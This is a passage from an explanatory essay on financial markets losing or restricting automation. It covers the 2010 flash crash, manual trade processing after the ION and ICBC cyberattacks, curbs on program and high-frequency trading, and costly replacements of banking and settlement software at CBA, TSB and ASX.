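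A market can also lose its automation while every exchange is running. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. As prices fell, many automated market makers and other fast traders stopped trading or cut back, some because their software paused automatically when prices moved abnormally. No one was ready to replace the liquidity they had supplied.

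Suppose market makers are offering to buy a share at $20.00, $19.99 and $19.98, and somebody else has left an offer to buy at one cent. A market order to sell normally goes through at about $20. If the market makers withdraw their offers, the matching engine follows the same rule as before and pairs the seller with the best offer left, which is one cent. Some shares sold for one cent that afternoon.

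In the flash crash, fast market makers suddenly withdrew while the market's other automated systems kept running. The sellers' software continued to send orders at full speed, and people had no time to decide whether to buy. The crash is good evidence that a market built around fast market makers can fail when they leave without notice, but much weaker evidence about a market that gives them up on a known date. With notice, pension funds and slower dealers could prepare to make offers of their own, and exchanges could refuse to execute trades at absurd prices.

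### Spreadsheets and a USB stick

In two incidents in 2023, people did process trades by hand for days, or at least came closer to it. Both began with cyberattacks.

The first affected ION, a London company whose software many brokers use to process derivatives, which are contracts such as futures whose value depends on the price of something else. ION shut off access to some of its services on January 31. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Sends World of Derivatives Trading Back to the 1980s* (2023) reports that traders and brokers tracked their deals on spreadsheets, and some firms typed trades one at a time into websites provided by the exchanges.

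The outage affected 42 of ION's clients, including about a fifth of the 67 firms that clear trades at CME, a large US derivatives exchange, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. Some clients had to delay their reports to regulators, and two days later staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, still described the problem as ongoing (CFTC (2023)). The firms seem to have concentrated on the trades and delayed the reporting, which is a sensible use of scarce staff for a few days. A firm that worked without ION's systems for years would need enough people to do both.

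In November 2023 a cyberattack disabled the systems of the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The brokerage settled Treasury trades for other firms, and the companies it settled through disconnected from it as a precaution. ICBC sent a messenger across Manhattan with the settlement details on a USB stick, according to Insurance Journal's *World's Biggest Bank Had to Trade Via USB Stick After Cyber Attack* (2023). BNY Mellon, the brokerage's settlement bank, then settled the trades manually, according to PYMNTS's *ICBC Subsidiary Disconnects From Electronic Settlement Platform Amid Cyberattack*.

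The brokerage said it cleared the Treasury trades its customers had made on Wednesday, November 8, and Thursday's repo trades, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. But Fortune (2023) says some transactions reportedly failed to clear and traders sent deals through other institutions. Those institutions' computers reduced the work that ICBC's staff had to do by hand, much as the other exchanges had helped investors in 2015.

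Traders still had trouble settling Treasury trades more than a day after the attack on ICBC, according to Caixin's *Treasury Settlement Delays Continue in Wake of ICBC Hack* (2023). Fedwire's securities service had separate problems on both days, so ICBC may not have caused all of the delay.

Here too, the firm needed extra money because work was late. Finadium, quoting Reuters, says the brokerage temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital, and its Chinese parent supplied cash to help repay it. An independent broker with the same staff and the same USB stick, but no parent to supply cash, might have failed within the week.

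BNY Mellon is the successor to the Bank of New York, whose software failed in 1985. The Bank of New York also needed help in September 2001, when the attack on the World Trade Center disabled its two main computer centers for bond trades. Time quotes an executive at a clearing company who had to send the records of $400 billion in bond deals to the bank by taxi.

In both the taxi and the USB stick cases, people carried data from one computer to another organization that could still process it, so neither was a return to paper. This is a useful fallback when a connection breaks or one firm's systems fail, but it works only while the receiving organization has a working system. We can learn little from these cases about what would happen if both organizations had given up their systems.

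### One day to catch up

How long people can keep a market going by hand also depends on how quickly trades must settle. Wall Street's clerks had five days to settle a trade in 1968, but US share trades now settle in one, which leaves much less time to work through a backlog.

Suppose a broker makes 1,000 trades a day and loses its software on Monday morning. Its staff can process 400 trades a day by hand, starting with the oldest. With next-day settlement, all of Monday's trades are due by the end of Tuesday. The staff have processed only 800 by then, so 200 are late. With five-day settlement, Monday's trades aren't due until the following Monday, and the broker misses its first deadline on the ninth working day.

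More generally, if a firm makes *v* trades a day, can process *m* of them by hand and has *L* days to settle each one, it can meet every deadline for about

*L* × *v* / (*v* − *m*)

days. In the example this is 1.7 days with next-day settlement and 8.3 days with five-day settlement. To last as long under next-day settlement as it could under the old rule, the broker would need enough staff to process 880 trades a day by hand, more than twice as many as it has.

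Faster settlement also means fewer unfinished trades when a system fails, an advantage the calculation leaves out. A firm that settles the next day has about one day's trades outstanding, while a firm that settles in five days could have five times as many. The faster firm's staff have less time, but fewer trades can go wrong, and its trading partners stand to lose less if it collapses.

Payments allow even less delay, since a bank has to make a CHAPS payment on the same day. The authorities therefore responded to failures by keeping payment systems open longer. The Bank of England extended the day by 3 hours and 40 minutes in 2014, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the early morning in 1985.

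Regulators and exchanges planning a withdrawal could do much more, because they set these deadlines. They might return to five-day settlement a year before switching anything off, and let firms train clerks while the software still handled most trades. But if the clerks could handle only 400 trades a day, the longer deadline would only postpone the first late trade by about a week. To avoid late trades indefinitely, the broker would have to hire enough people to handle all 1,000 trades or make fewer trades.

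## What happened when automated trading was restricted

Outages remove software without warning, but regulators and exchanges have also limited automated trading on purpose, while the rest of the market's software kept running. Some of these restrictions applied only to certain shares or on certain days, so researchers could estimate their effects by comparing those shares or days with unrestricted ones.

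### Program trading and the 1987 crash

On October 19, 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Many people blamed program trading, in which computers send orders for a long list of shares at once. They blamed two strategies in particular, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage.

Portfolio insurance limits an investor's losses by selling as prices fall. In a simple version, the manager of a $100 million fund tries to keep its value above $80 million by holding shares worth four times the gap between the two. The fund therefore starts with $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund is worth $92 million, and the gap of $12 million allows only $48 million in shares. The fund still holds $72 million in shares, so the manager must sell $24 million. When many funds follow such a rule, a fall in prices leads to sales that may push prices down further.

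These funds often sold stock index futures because one futures trade was easier than selling hundreds of different shares. Index arbitrage then spread the selling to the stock market. Suppose the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, cost $300 per unit of the index, while the future costs $298. Ignoring interest and dividends, an arbitrageur who buys the future and sells the shares makes $2, minus trading costs. This trade pushes the two prices closer together, but it also lowers share prices, which may trigger more selling by portfolio insurers.

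People disagreed from the start about how much of the crash this explained. *Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997) describes index arbitrage's role in making markets volatile as "alleged". The NYSE still restricted it, and the first version of the exchange's Rule 80A dates from April 1988, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). The rule limited the orders that traders could enter into the exchange's electronic systems once the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had moved 50 points in a day. The exchange also had a "sidecar", which held program-trading orders in a separate file for five minutes if the S&P 500 future fell 12 points (SEC, 1999).

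Share prices fell sharply again on October 13, 1989, and the NYSE proposed a tougher rule. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reported that most of the letters the SEC received asked it to reject the rule. The rule took effect in July 1990 for a one-year trial, and the SEC made it permanent in 1991.

Traders called this version the collar. After the Dow had fallen 50 points, an arbitrageur could sell an S&P 500 share at its current price only if the share's last price change was upward. If the last change was downward, he had to wait for a higher price. The reverse rule applied to purchases after a 50-point rise. The collar applied however an order reached the floor, so traders couldn't avoid it by having a clerk carry the order by hand.

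### What the collar changed

Overdahl and McMillan examined 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when the collar took effect partway through the day. They compared these with 27 occasions between October 1986 and July 1990 when the Dow moved 50 points but the rule did not yet exist. They measured trading for up to 90 minutes before and after the Dow reached the 50-point mark. The table gives their averages for days when the market fell. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay for a share and the lowest price a seller will accept.

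| | Collar: before | Collar: after | No collar: before | No collar: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage sales ($ million) | 124 | 45 | 100 | 130 |
| Bid-ask spread (hundredths of 1% of the price) | 96.3 | 100.3 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| Minute-to-minute volatility of share prices (hundredths of 1%) | 3.55 | 2.34 | 3.05 | 3.90 |

Without the collar, arbitrage sales grew by 30% after the 50-point mark. With it, they fell from $124 million to $45 million, which is 28% of the roughly $161 million they would have reached had they grown by 30%. Sales that brokers made for their customers fell from $25 million to $2 million.

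Share and futures prices stayed linked despite so little arbitrage, but gaps between them took longer to close. On rising and falling days combined, movements in share prices closed about 13% of the remaining gap each minute before the collar took effect and about 7% afterwards. At those rates alone, half of a gap would close in about five minutes before the collar and nine minutes after.

Investors and market makers seem to have done part of the arbitrageurs' work. Overdahl and McMillan connect their result to the economist Merton Miller's suggestion that investors can keep prices in two markets close together by shopping for the better price, as when a seller chooses whichever market pays more. A market maker who sees futures fall can also lower his own prices without waiting for an arbitrageur's order.

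The stock market could function for an afternoon with less than a third of its usual index arbitrage. It is less certain that it could have done so for years, because everyone knew that arbitrageurs would be free to trade again the next morning. Market makers who left their prices out of line overnight would have lost money to the arbitrageurs.

Spreads hardly changed when the collar applied, though Overdahl and McMillan had complete spread data for only 20 of the 39 occasions. Volatility clearly fell, but this helped investors less than it seems. If news justifies a 1% fall, prices that take ten minutes to fall are less volatile from minute to minute than prices that take two, but investors lose the same amount. The volatility of futures, which the collar did not cover, did not change significantly.

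The 50-point trigger was reached more often as share prices rose. Fifty points was about 1.7% of the Dow when it stood at 3,000, but less than 0.6% at 9,000, a level it reached in 1998. The NYSE imposed the collar 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, when it averaged more than once per trading day. In 1999 the NYSE switched to a trigger of about 2%, and the collar took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

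The exchange dropped the collar in October 2007. It told the SEC that the collar neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that index arbitrage had become one of many automated strategies. The SEC had already written in 1999 that it might make little sense to single out index arbitrage, the strategy that keeps the stock and futures markets aligned.

### A ban on short selling

In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC temporarily banned most short sales in nearly 1,000 financial companies' shares. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Market makers also sell short when they don't have the shares a customer wants. The ban prevented high-frequency traders from doing part of their business in those shares, although the SEC was not aiming at automation.

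*Shackling Short Sellers* compares shares covered by a short-selling ban with matched shares that were not. Short selling fell by about 65%. Spreads became much wider, prices became much more volatile within the day, and each trade moved the price much more.

The 2008 short-sale ban drove away slower investors as well as fast traders, so the harm that followed is not clear evidence against driving fast traders away. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2017), in *High frequency trading and the 2008 short-sale ban*, separated the two effects by using the fact that the ban affected each group more in some shares than in others. For example, if the spread widened by 1 cent in a share that lost mostly fast traders and by 4 cents in a share that lost mostly slower investors, losing the slower investors would probably have done more harm.

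"High Frequency Trading and the 2008 Short-Sale Ban" found that short selling by slower investors had improved liquidity, while short selling by high-frequency traders had reduced it. The fast traders were hitting other people's limit orders at out-of-date prices, which can discourage others from offering to trade. A ban on only the fast traders' short sales might therefore have helped. But the finding concerns only short sales of bank shares during a panic, so it doesn't show that a calm market would improve without high-frequency trading.

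### A fee on messages

Canada's restriction affected automated trading more directly. On April 1, 2012, its market regulator, IIROC, began charging traders in proportion to the number of messages they sent to the country's marketplaces. High-frequency traders send many messages because they keep placing and cancelling orders as prices move.

If the regulator needs $10 million, a firm that sends 5% of all messages pays $500,000. It could cut that to about $256,000 by sending half as many while its rivals carried on as before. But if every firm sent half as many, each would pay the same as at first. This kind of fee works rather like the race for speed in reverse, since a firm gains only by cutting its messages by a larger proportion than its rivals do.

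Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30% after the fee took effect and that spreads across the market widened by 9%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), which counts only high-frequency traders' messages, reports a fall of about 20%. The fee applied across Canadian marketplaces from the same day, so there was no exempt group of Canadian shares for comparison. Anything else that altered Canadian trading that April could also have affected these numbers.

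A 9% increase in the spread is noticeable but modest. If half the spread is counted as the cost of trading immediately, an investor buying 1,000 shares with a 10-cent spread would have paid about $50 before the increase and $54.50 after it. Malinova and colleagues found that institutions' costs rose when they used market orders, but small investors' costs did not.

For a pension fund buying half a million shares, the spread is only part of the cost of trading. Its order also pushes the price up while the fund is still buying. If the fee had widened the spread by a cent but reduced this price impact by two cents a share, the fund would have paid less overall. Spreads alone therefore can't show whether the fee hurt large investors.

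A tax on transactions would hit fast trading much harder than this. At 0.1%, the tax on a $20 share is 2 cents. A fund that holds the share for ten years will barely notice that, but a market maker who earns 1 cent a share would lose money on every trade and stop trading. *Sand in the Chips?* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2014) links the renewed interest in such taxes since the financial crisis partly to budget deficits. A government that needs the revenue has a reason to set the rate low enough for the trading to continue.

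### China moves the servers

China has recently gone further than Canada. High-frequency traders there used brokers' servers inside the exchanges' data centers to get their orders in first. In January 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) told brokers to remove these servers, according to Reuters' sources in Business Day's *China curbs high-speed traders by banning servers at exchange data centres* (2026). They said the order covered all the major stock and futures exchanges that the CSRC oversees. According to the Business Times' *China clamps down on high-speed traders, removing servers*, the Shanghai Futures Exchange gave brokers until the end of February to remove servers used by high-speed clients and until April 30 to remove those used by other clients.

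In a second step that summer, exchanges told brokers that they would close the local network lines inside their data centers on the evening of July 31, according to 金融界's *散户迎来重磅利好消息！取消量化交易机房内本地局域网直连行情特权* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Everyone would connect over outside lines, with a round trip of at least two milliseconds. A fund manager said in 杨's *交易所接入规范落地，券商服务器柜台迎调整，量化机构寻求机房解决方案* (2026) that the Shanghai Stock Exchange's price feed was already two milliseconds slower by early August.

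The effect of the two-millisecond delay on nearby firms depends on how the exchanges apply it. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If an exchange slows every nearby line until its round trip takes exactly two milliseconds, a firm next door has no advantage over one almost 200 kilometers away. But if it adds two milliseconds to every trip, the firm next door keeps its full lead. *毫秒之争 “近交易所”机房租金上涨*, in 证券时报, reported rising rents for machine rooms near the exchanges, so traders apparently still see some value in being close.

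Neither method helps a person trading by hand, who needs a good fraction of a second to react. A trader in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometers from Shanghai, would still be several milliseconds behind one in Shanghai. The rule mainly shifts an advantage from the fastest programs to those that are nearly as fast.

Traders in the 杨 article said that only a few ultra-fast strategies depend on this kind of speed, and that larger funds compete on research and risk management. They had an interest in reassuring their customers, but investors have continued to put money in. The Straits Times' *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders* reported in July that the assets of Chinese quant funds, which choose investments by computer model, had more than doubled in under a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan. Exchanges had cracked down on some of their high-frequency trading two years earlier,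 after funds were blamed for volatile prices. One fund manager, Lingjun, was penalized in 2024 when its models sold heavily within a short time. It tightened its controls and then led the large funds in 2025 with an average return above 70%.

The authorities are still adding rules. In June the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to prevent the abuse of technological advantages, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026). On October 12, four futures exchanges proposed penalties for six kinds of program-trading breach, including breaking the rules on server hosting and failing to act as required in an emergency. The penalties range from a warning to a ban from the market, according to 金融界's *事关程序化交易！四家期交所，最新发布→* (2026), and the proposal is open for public comment.

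### An exchange without its floor traders

In March 2020 the NYSE unintentionally tested the opposite change, removing people instead of automated systems. It closed its trading floor on March 23 because of COVID-19 and continued with computers alone. The floor had already shrunk from about 2,000 brokers a few decades earlier to only a few hundred just before it closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor*.

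*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared affected shares with a control group over the same weeks, because the pandemic was upsetting every share price at the time. It found that closing the floor led to wider spreads and larger pricing errors, which are gaps between a share's price and the best estimate of its value. The errors grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), so an error of 10 cents would become one of 10.2 to 10.6 cents.

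Roesch thinks a few hundred people on the trading floor make a difference to a market full of algorithms because they pass on information that electronic trading cannot, and because clients get better results when they can leave a broker some discretion. For instance, a broker who hears that a large seller is nearby may hold back a purchase for ten minutes.

The NYSE's own researchers also concluded that the floor was valuable, and estimated that it saved investors millions of dollars a day. The NYSE had an interest in that conclusion, because it uses its floor to stand out from competitors. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the NYSE's market share hardly fell during the closure, so customers did not leave in large numbers. The Congressional Research Service describes the overall research as mixed.

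An exchange that had automated nearly everything could thus send its remaining traders home and keep the market open with only a small loss of quality. Nobody has tried turning off the computers and relying on the brokers. A few hundred people might get better prices on some difficult orders, but they couldn't match buyers and sellers for billions of shares a day.

### Removing the reward for speed

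An exchange can discourage fast trading without fees or bans by changing its matching rules so that speed earns less. A firm that slows down alone would then lose less money to faster rivals, though trading would still be automated.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to traders' messages, such as orders and cancellations. Its effect depends on which messages it delays. In the earlier example, a market maker has shares on offer at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.05. Suppose it needs 1 millisecond to cancel the offer, while a faster firm can send a buy order in 0.1 milliseconds. If the exchange delays both messages by 2 milliseconds, the faster firm still wins, because its order arrives after 2.1 milliseconds and the cancellation after 3. If the exchange delays only the buy order, the cancellation arrives first and the market maker avoids selling at the old price.

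The second design has a drawback for ordinary investors. A pension fund's order to buy also waits for 2 milliseconds, and the market maker may withdraw the offer in the meantime because prices have moved elsewhere, so the fund can't always buy at the price it sees on the screen. But market makers who lose less to faster firms can offer better prices, so whether the fund gains depends on which effect is larger.

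Frequent batch auctions are a bigger change. The exchange collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. A firm that reacts in 0.1 milliseconds beats one that needs 0.2 only if the news arrives between 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds before an auction closes. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, about one in 1,000 pieces of news arrives in that window.

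The rest of the time, both firms' orders reach the same auction and must compete on price. If both want the shares on offer at $10.01, they will outbid each other until the price approaches $10.05, so the market maker receives nearly what the shares are worth. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster would help only in that rare interval, so firms would have little reason to spend millions on it.

People still could not take part at this pace. With an auction every minute, a US market that is open for six and a half hours would hold 390 auctions a day, and a person could follow a few shares and type in orders. With an auction every hour, floor brokers could collect orders by telephone. Longer gaps would let human traders take part, which a delay of two milliseconds does not, but investors would have to wait and would be exposed to news between auctions.

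### Dependence, lobbying or a poor rule

The collar lasted 17 years, and the market seems to have worked well under it. If traders had depended on index arbitrage from hour to hour, spreads should have jumped whenever the collar took effect, but Overdahl and McMillan found that they didn't. The rule's design explains its end better than such dependence does. Its trigger was fixed in points, so it went off very often once share prices had tripled, and the rule covered only one strategy while others multiplied.

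Lobbying is harder to rule out. Most of the comment letters in 1990 opposed the collar, but it was approved anyway, and the SEC's 2007 notice recorded no comments. But the NYSE itself asked to end the collar, and exchanges earn money when people trade. The NYSE may have wanted the extra orders and also been right that the collar did little.

The 2008 ban does not help decide between these explanations, because the SEC introduced it as a temporary emergency measure. The wider spreads do suggest that the market needed some of the traders it lost, although Brogaard and colleagues attribute the benefits of short selling to slower traders.

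In China, some of the pressure is for tighter rules. Eight investors who met Wu in July asked for quantitative trading to develop in a more regulated way, and small investors have complained loudly about it. The CSRC also has wider authority than the NYSE had, because it oversees all the major exchanges in mainland China. A trading firm can't avoid its rules by sending orders to another of those exchanges.

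Chen Xu, whose company BigQuant supplies technology to quant funds, told The Straits Times that quants had become mainstream and "there's no turning back". He has an interest in saying so, but the size of the funds suggests that turning back would at least be hard. Delaying their orders by two milliseconds leaves most of their business intact. To withdraw their models, the authorities would have to move 2.6 trillion yuan back to human stock pickers, whose returns in 2025 were more than 20 percentage points lower. Some of those stock pickers are now training their own AI models.

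## What replacing banking and settlement software has cost

Rules on automated trading mostly leave the software running. An institution that replaces its core banking or settlement system has to give up a program it has relied on for decades, though the work stays automated. Weizenbaum thought in 1972 that people could add to such programs but no longer change them much. Several large replacements have since tested that view.

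### Why old code is hard to leave

Many banks still keep accounts with programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Suppose a programmer at one of them wrote the interest calculation for savings accounts in 1975. In 1983 a colleague added two lines so that accounts from a newly acquired bank would round fractions of a cent down instead of up. Nobody wrote down the reason, and both programmers have retired, so the code is the only record of the rule. A new system that rounds every account the same way will sometimes differ from the old one by a cent, and the staff who notice won't know which system is right.

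The interest program also sends its results to other programs, such as those that print statements, report tax and run the mobile app. If 200 programs expect account numbers in a certain format, a bank that changes the format has to at least test all 200. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* lists things a bank has to replace along with the code, including data formats, compliance controls, disaster recovery arrangements and middleware, the software that carries data between programs.

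Customers keep spending while a bank replaces its software, so the bank usually has only a night or a weekend to make the final copy of their accounts. A bank that postpones the work for ten years will probably have more links between programs and, as the people who know the old code retire, fewer people who can explain them.

### Three ways to move

A bank can switch everything at once by copying all the accounts over a weekend and opening on Monday with the new system. This is the quickest method and avoids having to keep two systems synchronized, but it exposes every customer to any fault. If a fault locks out 5% of a bank's 5 million customers, 250,000 people can't get at their money.

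If the same bank moves 50,000 customers first, the fault locks out 2,500. Branch staff can help that many people while programmers repair the system. But moving in stages leaves some accounts on the old system and others on the new one, perhaps for years. Programmers have to build temporary links between the two systems and update both whenever tax rules change.

The bank can also run both systems in parallel. Each processes every transaction, the bank relies on the old system's results, and staff investigate any differences. The forgotten rounding rule would turn up the first time both systems calculated interest. Bank of America did something similar when it kept its bookkeepers to check ERMA. A parallel run is expensive, though, and it tests only what happens while it lasts. A run from March to October won't reveal a mistake in the year-end tax statements.

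These methods can be combined, and a bank might run the systems in parallel before moving its customers in stages.

### Commonwealth Bank's replacement

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in April 2008 that it would replace core systems more than 45 years old with software from SAP, a German company. It planned to spend A$580 million over four years. According to Finextra's *CBA selects SAP for core banking overhaul*, the bank had already prepared for two years. It chose to move in stages and to keep its customer relationship and internet systems, so fewer things could go wrong at once.

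In 2009 CBA added A$150 million to the budget for its core banking modernisation to include two subsidiaries. It later extended the deadline by a year and raised the total to A$1.1 billion, as Finextra's *CBA extends core banking deadline by one year as costs skyrocket* reported. That was 90% more than the first budget and about 50% more than the 2009 budget. The bank blamed "areas of added complexity", according to Finextra's *CBA pins future on PFM as core banking modernisation benefits kick in*.

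CBA moved customer records, retail deposits and retail transactions to the new system first. Banking Day's *IT overhaul working for CBA* reports that more than 11 million accounts were on it at that stage. Business accounts came next. iTnews' *CommBank declares core bank overhaul complete* reports that after five years the chief executive, Ian Narev, announced that all retail and business customers had their deposit and transaction accounts on the new system.

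Banking Day's *CBA on the IT edge* puts the final cost of Commonwealth Bank's replacement at A$1.1 billion over six years, or about A$183 million a year, with 1,500 people working on the project. The bank made a cash profit of A$7.8 billion in the year the project finished, according to iTnews' *CommBank leverages technology for record profit*, so the average annual cost was little more than 2% of that year's profit. A much smaller bank might find the same job harder to afford, because the number of rules and links in its software doesn't shrink in proportion to its number of customers.

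Commonwealth Bank has since switched core systems again. Its *Align, focus and believe* (2026) says the core, which supports 16 million customers and 40% of payments across the Australian economy, now runs in the cloud, and that the switch caused minimal disruption. The original core lasted more than 45 years, and its successor only about a dozen. Replacing the core seems to have become easier, at least for this bank, though it kept the same supplier. iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data* explains that the bank went from one version of SAP's software, on its own mainframes, to a newer version on Amazon's computers.

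Most of this comes from the bank or from reporters quoting it. Regulators seldom order an inquiry into a project that works, so the public record contains far more about why replacements fail than about why they succeed, and it can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

### TSB's single weekend

TSB, a British retail bank, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but went on using Lloyds' computer systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the regulator fined TSB, describes these systems as stable and able to handle growth. TSB could have kept using them until 2024. It wanted to leave because the agreement was temporary and it hoped to save money and make changes on its own terms. It could also have changed supplier but kept the code by paying another company to run a copy of Lloyds' system.

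Sabadell, a Spanish bank that bid for TSB in 2015, planned to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB set a date of November 5, 2017, which it later admitted was "based on very little information". In September 2017, TSB postponed the move. It publicly announced a new date of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a new plan.

IT Europa reports that TSB moved some services early, including cash machines, card payments and mortgages. But it moved most of the bank in a single migration that ended on April 22, 2018. Once TSB had moved the data, it could hardly go back to Lloyds' system.

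TSB's data arrived safely, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK financial regulators levy nearly 50 million in fines* (2022), but the new platform soon had faults that disrupted branches, telephone banking, the website and the app. The platform used two data centers that shared the work, so one could keep running if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together. Sabis, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed informally without telling the board, which had a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready. After the move, errors in how the two centers worked together cut off customers who were using the app and website.

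TSB's early stages had made this test harder. Sabis wanted to test one center to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, found that the bank had no separate place to test performance. TSB used the machines that already served customers, and protecting those customers limited what it could try. Moving in stages is safer only if a bank can still test the later stages properly.

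When TSB moved to a new banking platform, up to 1.9 million customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) puts the cost at £330 million for compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, or about £63 for each of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Regulators fined TSB another £48.65 million in 2022, according to the Bank of England. These figures exclude the cost of building the platform.

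Slaughter and May concluded that the system TSB launched was "neither stable nor complete" (Credit Strategy, *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*). TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, replied that the report didn't give the full picture. Computer Weekly quotes IBM's description of another bank, which carried out several trial migrations and reversed them, then opened its new system to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else. IBM sells this kind of work and chose its own example, but the method would have given TSB chances to stop the migration that it didn't have in April 2018.

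### Australia's share settlement system

CHESS, the system that clears and settles Australian share trades, dates from the 1990s. Its owner, the exchange company ASX, has no competitor in settling those trades. Around 2017 ASX began building a replacement on a distributed ledger, the kind of shared database that underlies cryptocurrencies. It planned to switch over in April 2023. But a 2022 review by the consultancy Accenture found serious deficiencies, and ASX stopped the project that November after spending about A$250 million, according to Information Age's *Checkmate*.

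In February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well", although its own staff had rated it red. In July 2026 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million (Markovic, 2026, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*).

ASX therefore kept using the old system, which failed on Friday, December 20, 2024. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Out-of-cycle assessment of ASX Clear Pty Ltd and ASX Settlement Pty Ltd* (2025) explains that since 2014 the code had miscounted the firms taking part in settlement. The program used this count to set how much memory it reserved. A week before the failure, one firm resigned, which took the count below a threshold, and the program cut the memory sharply. On December 20, more firms had trades to settle than the memory could hold. ASX had no tested alternative for settling them and had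 to postpone a whole day's settlement for the first time.

Only one core engineering team could work on the problem, and the investigation stopped for four hours on Saturday while the team rested. ASX asked for more outside help 28 hours after the failure. Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026) say in *Inquiry into ASX Group* that only a small group of long-serving staff knew the critical logic of CHESS. An overseas expert who had worked on the original system in the 1990s became available 41 hours after the failure and helped the team find the cause about six hours later. ASX installed a fix that afternoon and settled both days' trades on Monday.

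This partly supports Weizenbaum. Nobody noticed the mistake for ten years, and ASX's own engineers couldn't find it in a day. But someone who knew the code could, so the system was not beyond human understanding. ASX's problem was that it depended on a person who might have been unreachable or retired.

Whitfield and colleagues mostly blame ASX for spending too little. Over five years the company paid out 95% of its statutory profits as dividends. Its operating costs had been 23% to 38% of revenue, while the average at comparable exchanges was 40% to 46%. They concede that exchanges differ in size and services, but staff and customers also told them that ASX spent too little. If they are right, CHESS grew old largely because ASX was unwilling to pay for a replacement.

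Keeping CHESS also caused problems. In March 2020, when trading surged at the start of the pandemic, CHESS ran short of capacity and the regulator told firms to trade less. Blake Briggs, chief executive of the Financial Services Council, whose members include pension funds, blames the delays in replacing CHESS for Australia still taking two days to settle trades, according to The Business Times' *ASX needs to bolster tech before shortening trade settlement, experts say*.

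ASX's second attempt uses an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services, introduced in two stages. The new clearing software went live in April 2026, at a cost of around A$125 million, according to FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026). It has been running under normal support since June. Settlement and the share ownership register will follow in 2029, according to ASX's *CHESS public roadmap update report*. ASX says that using two stages greatly reduces the risk. Until 2029, the market needs both the new clearing software and the old settlement software, which failed in 2024. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted in its *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2025) that key staff were supporting the replacement while maintaining old systems.

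In September 2026 the central bank said ASX was still falling short in several important areas, including governance and risk management, according to The Business Times' *RBA pressure on ASX persists as clearing shortcomings remain* (2026). In October ASX's new chief executive forecast capital spending of A$180–200 million for the financial year, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026).

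### Changing a credit score

American mortgage lenders have waited years to use a different credit scoring model, even though such a model should be easier to replace than a settlement system. A scoring model produces one number, and a lender can calculate another alongside it.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee them and sell them to investors in bundles. Since the late 1990s they have relied on Classic FICO, a credit score designed by the company Fair Isaac, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). A 2018 law required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving other scores, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026). The agency began that work in 2020.

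In July 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO credit score. Four months later Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still weren't accepting it. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) explains that lenders were waiting for a new table of fees. Fannie and Freddie adjust the price of a loan according to the borrower's score. Suppose the fee on a $300,000 loan is 1% at a score of 700 and 0.75% at 720. If the new model gives 720 to someone who scored 700 on the old one, the borrower saves $750 despite being no less likely to default.

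Setting fees sensibly requires knowing how often borrowers with each new score failed to repay, which means calculating new scores for old loans. Investors who use scores to predict how a bundle of mortgages will perform also need this history. Lenders didn't have it for FICO 10T, Fair Isaac's own newer model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised FICO 10T scores for loans they had acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, according to MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. They released historical data in July 2026, according to *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file* (Nunes, 2026).

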